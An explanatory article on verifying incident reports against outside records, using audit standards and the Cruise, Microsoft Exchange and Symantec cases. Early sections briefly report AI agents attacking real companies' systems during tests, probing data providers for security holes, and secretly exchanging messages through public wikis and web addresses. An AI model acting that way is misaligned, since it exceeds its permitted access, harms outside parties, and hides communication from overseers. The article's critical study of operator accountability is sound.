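# Checking operators' incident reports against records held by regulators and third parties

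## Incident reports and the records that can test them

An incident report is an organisation's account of something that went wrong with a system it runs. For example, a carmaker might describe a crash to a road-safety agency, or an AI company might announce that one of its models broke into someone else's computers. The report can be a formal filing, a letter to the people affected, a blog post, or a short summary that the organisation later corrects. Checking it means comparing it with records the organisation did not make or does not control, such as a bystander's video or a log a regulator already holds.

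The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system and reports on it. For the most advanced AI systems, which the industry calls frontier AI, the operator is usually the developer. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "incident reporting" only for formal notice to a government authority. A wider sense that includes statements to the press suits checking better, because an operator can give a regulator one version and the press another.

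The operator usually gives the first account of an incident and holds most of the evidence behind it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that regulations and technical standards mostly make the companies that build or deploy an AI system responsible for monitoring it, and those companies work from operational data that outsiders rarely see. The operator also has a stake in what the account says, because it may affect fines, lawsuits and customers.

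The strength of that temptation is debatable. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that AI developers have only weak incentives to mislead. California's SB 53 requires them to publish how they assess and limit risks, and regulators can use that record against them if their safety claims later prove incomplete or false. But this argument holds only if someone discovers that the claims were incomplete or false, which requires evidence the operator cannot withhold.

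Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real companies' systems during security tests, and assured Congress that the safeguards in its commercial products would have prevented the behaviour. In September 2026, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives writing as a critic, replied that this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs. His letter acknowledged that Anthropic had already committed itself to an independent review, and the following week the company published the log of the most serious incident. Casar's complaint was that outsiders had no means of checking the assurance, so it would have been valid even if the assurance was true.

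Errors also have innocent causes, so a mistake in a report does not by itself show that the operator lied. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short legal deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports when they are set as if the operator had already worked out the cause.

### Correct is not the same as complete

A report is correct if its statements are true, and complete if it leaves out nothing it should contain. Auditors have long kept the two apart. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the current US standard on audit evidence, separates the claim that recorded transactions really occurred from the claim that the accounts include every transaction they should. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, oversees the auditors of US listed companies.)

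Testing for overstatements and testing for omissions start from different records. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023)* (2023), the Irish audit regulator's version of the international standard, has an example about a company's debts to its suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the company has overstated those debts can start from the ledger and look for evidence supporting each entry. An auditor who suspects that debts are missing has to start from unpaid invoices, the suppliers' own statements and the payments the company made afterwards, because a missing debt is not in the ledger.

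A checker can test whether an incident report is correct by looking for a record that supports each statement in it. To test whether the report is complete, the checker starts from the records and looks for each recorded event in the report.

### Who made a record, and who holds it

An *outside record* is one that someone other than the operator made or holds. A record's *origin* is who made it, and its *custody* is who has it and could alter or withhold it.

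Suppose a driverless forklift in a warehouse knocks over a worker, the warehouse company's own camera films it, and the company gives the video to the safety regulator that afternoon. The regulator's copy protects against anyone at the company altering, deleting or withholding the video after the handover. If the company later trims its own copy, for example, the regulator can compare the two. But the company could have altered the video in the hours before the handover, and it chose where to hang the camera and when to switch it on. Only a record made by someone outside the company protects against those problems.

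| Who made it | Who holds it | Example from the warehouse | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Company | The video on the company's server | The company chose what to film, and can edit or delete the file |
| Company | Regulator | The same video after the handover | The company chose what to film, and had the file to itself until the handover |
| Outsider | Company | A repair contractor's inspection note in the company's files | The company can change or lose the note |
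| Outsider | Outsider | The ambulance service's call log | The ambulance service can be mistaken |

The contractor's note is the easiest record to misjudge because it looks independent. Auditors now have a rule for such records, paragraph .10A of AS 1105, which covers electronic information that a company received from others and then passed to its auditor. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) gives cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders as examples. The auditor must learn where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and must then test either whether the company modified it or the company's controls over it. According to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), a notice from an accountants' association, the rule applies to financial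 years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so auditors are using it for the first time on accounts for 2026.

It also matters when a record was made. A *contemporaneous record* dates from the event or just after it, before anyone had settled on an explanation. The forklift's motor log is contemporaneous, even though the company's machine produced it. A summary that the regulator writes six weeks later from interviews with the company's managers is an outside record in both origin and custody, but it may mostly repeat the operator's account.

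### Three ways a report can fail

An operator can omit an incident, omit a fact about an incident it reports, or report the facts accurately but explain them wrongly. Exposing each of these problems requires a different kind of record.

An incident missing from a report can be found only through a record that exists for some other reason, ideally one that outsiders both made and hold. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of recent AI incidents, describes such a case. Transluce, an independent AI laboratory, went through the records of urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses. It found that AI agents (models that independently carry out tasks over many steps) had probed public data providers for security holes on three occasions between 25 May and 21 June 2026. None of the attempts succeeded. Transluce tied two of them to OpenAI by their shared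 targets, tactics and timing, which is good evidence but still an inference.

That September, outside researchers also found in public records that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. Willison (2026) relayed the discovery within hours in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Zenity Labs, a security firm, then searched elsewhere, and its *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* describes about 1,000 more messages, previously unreported, that agents had written into web addresses on public testing sites. Neither discovery shows how much OpenAI already knew.

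Operators sometimes miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts (each the log of one AI run) before it disclosed three incidents in July 2026, but it missed a fourth. It found the fourth in its own records in August, while assembling transcripts for a review by METR, an outside evaluator.

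The lack of a published incident report is weak evidence that nothing happened. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 AI agents in which researchers found published security incidents or concerns for only five. The other 25 may have had none, or their developers may not have looked for any, or may have found some and not published them.

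Lawyers call an account with a missing fact a half-truth. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions, in which the speaker says nothing. SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the court, relays Justice Sotomayor's illustration: a child who eats a whole cake and keeps quiet about it has made a pure omission, while one who admits only to having had dessert has told a half-truth. Half-truths are hard to catch because every sentence in them checks out. Catching them takes a contemporaneous record of the whole event, starting before the operator's account does and continuing after it ends. How much of the event the record covers matters more than who made it. The operator's own video can be enough, as it was after a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, provided that the video is uncut and an outsider watches all of it.

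An operator's explanation of an incident is harder to test. In July 2026 Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures, and said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. The models had written this in their reasoning. In September the company withdrew that explanation after rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts with the evidence changed. It concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that favoured carrying on. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements.

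The facts of who attacked whom stayed the same throughout, so Lemieux and Abouzeid score confidence about who acted separately from confidence about why. Of the 16 entries in their table of incidents, 13 score high on who acted, but only one, an academic experiment on pricing, scores high on why. The developer is the only source for at least half of the entries.

Third parties' records are little help in detecting a wrong explanation. A server's traffic log can show that a model attacked the server, but not why. To check the explanation, outsiders need the operator's internal records and preferably the chance to rerun the system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore proposes that developers keep documentation and a change log for each model version, and that they give investigators secure access to the system when an incident is severe enough to justify it. Until someone has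 made these checks, an operator's stated cause is best treated as provisional. The European Commission's draft reporting template takes this approach. According to Sidhu and colleagues, operators initially give only the likely cause and leave definitive root causes for the final report.

### How auditors rank evidence, and where the ranking stops

Auditors face a similar problem every year because the company they audit keeps the books. The PCAOB's standard ranks evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source above evidence from inside the company alone. It also ranks evidence that auditors obtain directly above evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents above copies and scans. IAASA adds that documents are more reliable than oral statements. For example, a written record made at the time of a meeting is more reliable than a later spoken account of the discussion.

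Auditors can still use internal evidence, and can give it more weight where the company has effective controls over how its staff prepare and keep it. Under the PCAOB's rules, however, auditors cannot conclude whether a control works solely by questioning company personnel, and they cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of it. Interviewing five employees who have all read the same internal summary provides roughly as much evidence as interviewing one.

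The ranking is only a presumption, and the international standard explicitly warns that an independent source can still be unreliable, for instance because it lacks knowledge. An ambulance service may log the wrong time because the caller guessed. IAASA also tells auditors to consider whether the company could have influenced an outside source, and how that source prepared its information. Lack of knowledge matters most for questions of cause, where the operator's engineers may be the only people who understand the system. For those questions the best evidence is often internal, so applying the ranking mechanically can mislead.

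When two records conflict, the PCAOB requires the auditor to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict and to consider what it means for the rest of the audit, so the higher-ranked record does not prevail automatically. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020), the British version of the standard, also treats missing information as evidence, such as a statement that management declines to give. But an operator may have privacy or security reasons for withholding a log, so a refusal does not show that the log would have been damning.

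The wording of the international standard may soon change. The IAASB, which writes the standard, is taking comments on its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) until 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027.

### The order of work

A check of an incident report goes through six steps, and doing them out of order causes trouble.

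1. List the claims. Break the report into statements that a record could contradict, and do it before opening the records. Otherwise whatever happens to turn up decides which claims get a check.
2. Find the records and preserve them. This is the urgent step. IAASA cautions that some electronic information becomes irretrievable after a time, for example when files change and no backups exist, so a request to keep the logs should go out well before anyone knows which logs matter.
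3. Test the records themselves. Someone has to establish who made each one, whether it is whole, and who has held it since. The documented history of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it is its *chain of custody*.
4. Compare, from the report to the records and then back again. Any difference is a *discrepancy*, whatever its cause. A badly set clock produces one as easily as a lie does.
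5. Estimate what is missing. Comparison reaches only the incidents that left a trace somewhere, but two separate lists of incidents, if they overlap, allow an estimate of how many are on neither.
6. Decide who should hold the evidence next time. If the check failed because the operator had the only copy of a log, the remedy may be *third-party custody*, in which someone else keeps the evidence, or a copy of it, under rules of access that both sides agreed before anything went wrong.

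## The Cruise crash of October 2023: a company's account against a video

In 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran a fleet of driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October one of them hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. Most of the accounts Cruise gave over the following days left out the dragging, although its own cameras had filmed it.

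Outsiders know an unusual amount about what happened inside Cruise. The company hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to analyse the crash. Cruise (2024) then filed both reports with a state regulator, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges their scattered timelines into one.

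### From the crash to the first briefing

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing a downtown street against the pedestrian signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. Its driver fled. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 mph.

The Cruise car braked to a halt in under two seconds, stood still for less than a tenth of a second, and moved off again. According to Exponent, its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after a side impact. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not detect that it was already in the outermost lane. It reached 7.7 mph and stopped only when the software detected that one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. The sequence took 8.8 seconds from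 first contact to final stop.

Some people working for Cruise knew about the dragging early. According to Koopman's timeline, contractors in Arizona who assisted the cars remotely had a live connection within five seconds, while the car was still moving. At the scene, another contractor found blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and photographed the trail. But Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee learned of the dragging that night. Executives received a 14-second clip that ended before the car moved off again. News reports were blaming Cruise without mentioning the Nissan, and the clip proved them wrong, so staff made a slowed-down version to show reporters.

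The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28 a.m. By then an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a chat channel with 77 employees. Employees discussed it in two meetings before 8 a.m., one of them for senior leaders, and more than 100 employees had heard about it before Cruise first briefed a regulator. The leaders considered correcting the statement Cruise had already given the press but decided not to. One participant recalled that they thought Cruise would lose credibility by editing it.

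### What Cruise told each body

Cruise answered to three regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety nationwide. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies to carry passengers in them. Cruise also briefed city officials and reporters.

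| Audience | When | Form | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Night of 2 October to the afternoon of 3 October | Statement, background notes and a 21-second video | The dragging. The notes said the car stopped immediately after impact |
| Mayor's office | 3 October, morning | Video call with the full video, over a poor connection | Any spoken mention of the dragging |
| DMV director | 3 October, 8:28 a.m. | Email summary | Everything the car did after the impact |
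| NHTSA | 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | Video call | The dragging. The video cut out before it |
| DMV and Highway Patrol | 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | Meeting, partly by video | Any spoken mention of the dragging. The two sides dispute what the video showed |
| CPUC | 3 October, about 12:30 p.m. | Phone call | The dragging |
| NHTSA | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. | Copy of the full video | Nothing |
| NHTSA | 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | One-day report | The dragging |
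| City transport, police and fire officials | 3 October, 3:30 p.m. | Video call with the full video, no technical trouble | Nothing, once the officials asked |
| NHTSA | 10 October | Ten-day report | The dragging |
| DMV | 13 October | A different, six-camera video, then a copy of the full one | The first video lacked the clearest front views |
| CPUC | 19 October | Written answers and a copy of the full video | The text mentioned pulling over, but not the woman under the car |
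| NHTSA | 3 November | Thirty-day report | Nothing essential: it said the car pulled the woman forward |

The notes for reporters said that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". This was narrowly true, since the car did stop for a fraction of a second. The communications staff who drafted the line just after midnight did not know about the dragging. Their team was still giving the line to reporters the next afternoon, when its senior members did know, and several outlets published versions of it. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, a commentary by the legal scholar Smith, treats this as the worst part of the affair and argues that at some point Cruise began to mislead the public intentionally. The timing supports this argument, because by that afternoon Cruise had discussed a correction and rejected it.

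The email to the DMV's director is harder to judge. A journalist obtained it through a public records request, and Vice's *Cruise Exec Omitted Pedestrian Dragging In Summary of Self-Driving Car Incident* prints the text. The email describes the Nissan, the woman's fall, the hard braking and the impact, then her journey to hospital, without mentioning that the car dragged her. Vice called it concrete evidence that Cruise initially misled the DMV. The account was incomplete, but the email does not prove that its writer knew about the dragging. He belonged to the chat channel where the engineer had posted, but he does not appear to have attended either of the early meetings.

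NHTSA's rules require a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so the one-day report should have described the dragging. The paralegal who wrote the draft had not heard about the dragging. He sent the draft for approval to colleagues including Cruise's deputy general counsel, who that morning had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue" in a meeting to prepare for NHTSA. The reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and made other small edits, but nobody pointed out that the dragging was missing.

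For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident and how the woman was. A colleague answered no, meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA that there were no updates. No lawyer appears to have read that report before the paralegal filed it. The third report mentioned the dragging after GM pressed for it and Cruise's chief legal officer ordered the change.

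The CPUC's complaint was about a phone call from Cruise. In a sworn statement filed by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), the analyst who took the call says she was told that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. She says the caller neither mentioned the dragging nor offered any video. The caller says he offered the video and she declined. Quinn Emanuel found an internal message of 10 October, written before the CPUC complained, in which one of the caller's colleagues said Cruise had offered the video. This gives his account some support, but the message came from his own company a week after the call.

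Three weeks after the crash, Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared" information with all three regulators, including the full video. Jin and Shepardson reported that the CPUC analyst called this inaccurate. Her colleague Dilgassa (2023) swore that Cruise had sent the video only in reply to a formal request.

### How the omission came out

NHTSA asked for the video on the morning of 3 October, before its meeting with Cruise, and received it that afternoon. Cruise's one-day report arrived less than an hour later. NHTSA says it discovered the omission in the report by viewing the video. On 16 October it opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

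The DMV learned of the second movement only by talking to another agency, according to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). A DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the agency was NHTSA. The public learned of it from Forbes, which on 6 October quoted a city politician who said the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Cruise had received the reporter's questions the day before and chose not to answer them.

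So the decisive record was a video that Cruise had made and NHTSA held. Its value depended on Cruise having sent all of it. If Cruise had sent the 14-second clip instead, an investigator would have needed other evidence, such as bystanders' videos on social media. The morning after the crash, a Cruise engineer pointed out that these videos showed where the car had ended up. Anyone who compared them with Cruise's footage from before the impact could work out that the car had moved.

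### Withheld footage or a bad connection

The DMV said in its order that the footage it saw at the 3 October meeting ended with the car's first stop. The Highway Patrol, which had people at the meeting, backed the DMV's account. Cruise insisted that it had shown the complete video multiple times, and stood by that claim when CalMatters asked it about the Highway Patrol's statement.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but that the DMV probably could not see all of it. The engineer sharing his screen had a faulty internet connection, and the picture froze or went blank. His colleagues said nothing about the dragging because they had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. The firm called this approach fundamentally flawed. It added that the dispute over which video the DMV saw was irrelevant, since no one disputed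 that Cruise had failed to mention the dragging to the DMV.

The evidence about what was on the screen is mixed. Right after the meeting the engineer apologised to a colleague for "bandwidth issues", which supports the account of connection trouble. But the meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip, and one Cruise participant remembered the meeting as the DMV did. A forensic search of the engineer's computer established that he had the full video and had shared his screen for over 20 minutes, but not which file he had played. Ten days after the meeting, when Cruise showed the DMV a different video, an official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. If Cruise's staff reported that remark accurately, the full video may well have been on screen on 3 October, but it could still have frozen before the dragging. The law firm's report cites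 no recording of the call.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise was unlikely to have tried to hide from the DMV a video that it sent to NHTSA the same day. This is evidence against a plan to suppress the video, but weaker evidence against a hope that nobody would notice the dragging. Employees told the investigators, partly at second hand, that someone who attended the DMV meeting had said afterwards that they were lucky the officials had not asked. After the NHTSA call, a Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. He expected questions once NHTSA had the full version. The same lawyer supervised the paralegal and suggested changes to the one-day report, which still left out the movement.

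### The limits of a hired investigator

Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM. The firm conducted 88 interviews and had access to more than 205,000 documents, but it interviewed no regulators, so it had direct testimony from only one side of every disputed conversation. Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff during the investigation, and some witnesses then declined to talk or did not reply. They included remote operators who had watched the crash and contractors who had been at the scene.

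Smith points out that the report barely mentions GM, even though Cruise included the dragging in its third NHTSA report at GM's urging. Koopman advises readers to assume that both the law firm's report and Exponent's present Cruise as favourably as possible. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and stated that it could not guarantee their accuracy or completeness. It concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid hitting the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. Koopman points to Exponent's own calculation that braking at the moment she entered the car's lane would have avoided any contact.

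In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The admission is the strongest evidence against the law firm's conclusion, though the two do not strictly contradict each other. When Cruise published the firm's report, it described the finding on intent as covering the oral briefings of 3 October, whereas the criminal charge was about the written report. A company may also admit a charge to avoid a trial. But Quinn Emanuel had attributed the written omissions to poor oversight and a misreading of the rules, and Cruise has now formally accepted a worse explanation.

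The investigation still has value, though the documents a hired investigator publishes deserve more weight than its conclusions about its client. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for the investigation's thoroughness and for publishing the report, and almost every fact that critics use against the company comes from messages reproduced there.

### The penalties

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to deploy driverless cars and to test them without a safety driver. The CPUC suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers the same day. The two suspensions grounded about 150 robotaxis in San Francisco, by CalMatters's count. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. The chief executive resigned within weeks, and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Welch (2024), in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings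 in Cruise robotaxi debacle*.

In June 2024 Cruise settled with the CPUC for $112,500, the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). It had first offered $75,000 (IoT World Today, *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*). NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for the incomplete crash reports. The accompanying consent order, a binding two-year settlement that NHTSA can extend for a third year, requires Cruise to submit a plan for correcting its reporting, meet the agency every quarter, and disclose its mileage, fleet size, software updates and traffic violations.

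In the criminal case, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms.

The three government fines add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business once valued at around $30 billion. Losing the permits cost far more. Koopman argues that Cruise had to stop operating mainly because of its failure to disclose, more than the crash itself. He may be right, but the DMV based the suspension on both the misrepresentation and the danger of the car's behaviour, and it is unclear whether either alone would have been enough.

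### What a checker can learn from it

The clearest practical lesson is to ask for a copy of a recording rather than just watch it. NHTSA had the file within three hours of its meeting, and no one has since disputed what it received. The DMV watched the video over a screen share and got its copy ten days later, which led to a dispute over what it had been shown that even a forensic search could not settle.

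Someone also has to watch the recording to the end and ask about it. According to Cruise, an adviser at the mayor's office noticed the car move again but asked nothing. The city's transport, police and fire officials had Cruise replay the video up to half a dozen times and asked directly whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. That was the only briefing on 3 October in which Cruise discussed the dragging.

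Regulators benefit from comparing what an operator has told each of them. Before the DMV had a copy of the video, it learned from a conversation with NHTSA that Cruise's briefing had been incomplete. Members of the public could not make this comparison, but they could ask for the DMV's records. The correspondence in MuckRock's *Cruise incident (Department of Motor Vehicles)* shows that when someone requested the department's recordings and reports of the crash, it withheld them as investigatory files.

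This case does not show that omissions usually come to light, because the crash drew more press coverage than any earlier Cruise incident and NHTSA asked for the video within hours. NHTSA says Cruise later amended four of its other crash reports to add detail. Those crashes had attracted far less attention.

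## How to compare an incident report with outside records

NHTSA could test Cruise's written report against one video that covered the whole crash, but few incidents leave such a complete record. More often, several organisations each hold a record of part of the event, and the checker has to work out which part of the report to test against each one. This is easier once the report has been split into separate claims.

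### Splitting the report into claims

Suppose the company whose driverless forklift knocked over a worker sends the safety regulator this account: "At about 2 p.m. on Tuesday a forklift made contact with an employee in Bay 4 because of a sensor fault. One person suffered minor injuries. Staff stopped the vehicle immediately, and we are reporting the incident on the day we learned of it." These three sentences contain at least seven claims: the time, the place, the cause, how many people were hurt, how badly, what the staff did, and when the company knew.

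Each claim should be narrow enough for a single record to prove it wrong. "Staff stopped the vehicle immediately" is still too broad, because it combines the claim that a person stopped the forklift, rather than its own software, with the claim that this took only a moment. Words like "immediately", "a small number" and "never" need a figure or a definition before anyone can test them. It helps to write down the loosest reading that would make the sentence true next to the way an ordinary person would read it. Cruise's statement that its car stopped immediately after the impact was true on the loosest reading but badly misleading on the ordinary one.

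Explanations need the most splitting into separate claims, since they tend to mix what the operator observed with what it inferred. The checker should also list obvious questions that the report leaves unanswered, such as what a forklift did after it hit a worker, because checking only the report's statements would miss these omissions.

### Who else would hold a trace

For each claim, the checker asks who else would have a record if the claim were true, and who would have one if it were false.

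| Claim | Who else may hold a trace | What the trace could show |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ambulance service, phone company, bystanders | When someone called for help |
| Place | Ambulance crew, the injured worker, the landlord's cameras | Where the crew found the worker |
| Cause | Sensor supplier, repair contractor, other customers with the same forklift, public recall registers | Whether anyone had reported the fault before |
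| Number affected | Hospitals, insurers, unions, courts | Injuries or legal claims that the report leaves out |
| When the operator knew | Whoever told it: a worker, a customer, a supplier, another regulator | The date of the warning |
| What the operator did | Customers, suppliers, other regulators | Whether the forklifts were back at work that afternoon |

Anyone outside the company who warned the operator about a problem may have kept a copy of the warning, which can help checkers establish when the operator knew. Checkers easily overlook this question because it seems to concern only what happened inside the company.

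Some useful records are held by people with no connection to the operator. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for the US government and others. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US officials and private-sector security experts, is the fullest account. Investigators used legal process to obtain a copy of a disk from the company that had rented the hackers a server. The State Department later found one more compromised account by analysing a seized server.

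### Preserving records before asking for explanations

The checker should ask all these holders to preserve their records before asking the operator to explain itself. Even a hospital that cannot release a patient's file can make sure nobody deletes it. The request should name the systems and the period, which should start well before the reported beginning of the incident. Microsoft at first told the US Department of Commerce that the hackers had taken its data on 21 June. Later logs showed that they got in on 6 June, so a request that covered only the reported date would have missed the first two weeks.

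Asking for explanations early can also send the search in the wrong direction. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected, on Microsoft's initial advice, that the hackers were stealing login tokens (the digital passes that keep a user signed in) from people's devices, particularly Apple mobile devices. It spent the first two days of its investigation collecting devices from victims, but the theory was wrong. Microsoft had believed it too and was not trying to deceive anyone.

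This order applies to explanations, but if the harm may still be going on, someone has to tell the operator at once, as the State Department told Microsoft within a day of the first odd signs. A preservation request also can't recover something that nobody recorded. Commerce had not paid for Microsoft's premium logging, and Microsoft switched it on after the break-in but had never collected those logs for the earlier period.

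### Aligning clocks, identifiers and definitions

Two honest records of the same event often disagree until someone converts them to the same terms. The simplest case is a difference in time zones. An event at 19:20 GMT on 14 September happens on 15 September in Tokyo. If a clock is wrong, the checker can correct for it by finding one event that was timed by both clocks. Suppose a forklift's log shows an emergency stop at 14:03:10, but the ambulance service logged the call for help at 14:01:40, apparently before the accident. The warehouse's phone system logged the same call at 14:04:10. If the forklift and the phone system share a clock, that clock is two and a half minutes ahead of the ambulance service's. The stop therefore happened at 14:00:40 on the ambulance service's clock, one minute before the call.

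An incident may have begun before the earliest available log entry. Microsoft published 15 May as the start of the 2023 intrusion, but the Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because Microsoft had based the date on logs that are normally kept for only 30 days.

A checker can use identifiers such as serial numbers, vehicle numbers and account names to tell whether two entries describe the same thing. Without them, the checker can count one event twice or merge two into one. Differences in definitions are harder to notice. Two injury totals can differ and both be right if, for example, a warehouse counts an injury only when the worker needed a hospital, while the ambulance service counts everyone it treats.

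### Marking each claim

With the records aligned, each claim gets one of four marks.

- *Confirmed*: a record that does not itself derive from the operator's account agrees with it.
- *Contradicted*: a reliable record and the claim cannot both be true.
- *Unsupported*: the checker has looked where the evidence ought to be and found none, but nothing rules the claim out.
- *Untestable*: no record that could settle the claim exists, or whoever has it will not share it.

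People often confuse the last two, which can be told apart by asking whether the event would have left a trace. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tested this in the Microsoft case. It copied the hackers' method of extracting email and concluded that they could not have avoided creating entries in a log called MailItemsAccessed. An organisation that had this log could therefore learn something from finding no suspicious entries in it. The British victims did not have the enhanced logs, so their lack of entries was not evidence either way, and the National Cyber Security Centre had difficulty verifying what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

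When a claim can't be tested, the reviewer should note why, because a log deleted on schedule reflects differently on the operator than one the operator declined to produce.

### Judging a discrepancy

When a report and a record disagree, it makes sense to check the ordinary explanations first. The two may count different things, cover different sites or periods, or record times differently. For example, a hospital record of three people from a warehouse being treated on Tuesday does not contradict a report that an incident there injured one person that day, if the other two had cut themselves on packaging.

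If the report and the outside record still differ, the checker needs to establish what the operator knew on the day it reported. The best evidence is a message, meeting note or other document written by that day. A useful finding names who knew and when, and says whether that person wrote the report, reviewed it or could have stopped it. Saying only that "the company knew" is too vague, because the person who wrote the report may not have known. More than 100 Cruise employees had heard that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian when a paralegal who did not know this drafted the report to NHTSA.

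The next step is to check whether the operator corrected the report after learning it was wrong, and whom it told. If it only told a regulator privately, its public statement remains uncorrected.

The operator should then have a chance to reply before anyone publishes a conclusion, because it may know something that explains the discrepancy. It is better to ask an open question ("When did the forklift stop?") before showing the contradicting record, so that the operator cannot fit its answer to the record. Each claim in the reply should be marked in the same way as the claims in the report.

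| Finding | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The report was wrong, and the people responsible for it believed it | A reliable record that contradicts it, and no sign that they knew better |
| Late correction | The operator learned that the report was wrong and took too long to say so | The date it learned, the date it told the readers, and what they could have done in between |
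| Omission | The report lacks something it should have contained | A record of the missing fact, and the rule, question or promise that called for it |
| Concealment | Someone knowingly kept the fact from the readers | Proof of knowledge at the time and of purpose, such as a message, an altered file or a decision not to tell |

Findings of omission, error, late correction and concealment can overlap. An omission may be innocent or deliberate, and an error becomes a late correction if the operator discovers it but delays correcting it. Neither the size of a discrepancy nor its benefit to the operator proves concealment. The operator usually holds the messages that would prove intent, so an outside check that finds no evidence of concealment does not rule it out.

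### Symantec's test certificates, 2015

Symantec, a security company, was also a large certificate authority, meaning it issued the digital certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Someone with a false certificate for google.com and its private key could impersonate Google and read the passwords people typed.

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. A pre-certificate is the version that a certificate authority submits to public logs before issuing the final certificate, and browser makers treat issuing one as equivalent to issuing the certificate. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found it in Certificate Transparency logs, which are public lists of certificates designed so that nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. The logs that held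 this entry included one run by Google and one run by DigiCert, another certificate authority, so companies other than Symantec held the record.

The Register's *Symantec fires staff caught up in rogue Google SSL cert snafu* (2015) quotes Symantec's first statement, which said staff had wrongly issued "a small number" of test certificates for three domains. Symantec dismissed the employees involved. On 2 October, its *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) listed 23 certificates affecting five organisations: six for Google, seven for the browser company Opera, and ten for three others it did not name. The company described its review as exhaustive and said it had covered more than 100,000 test certificates going back to 1995.

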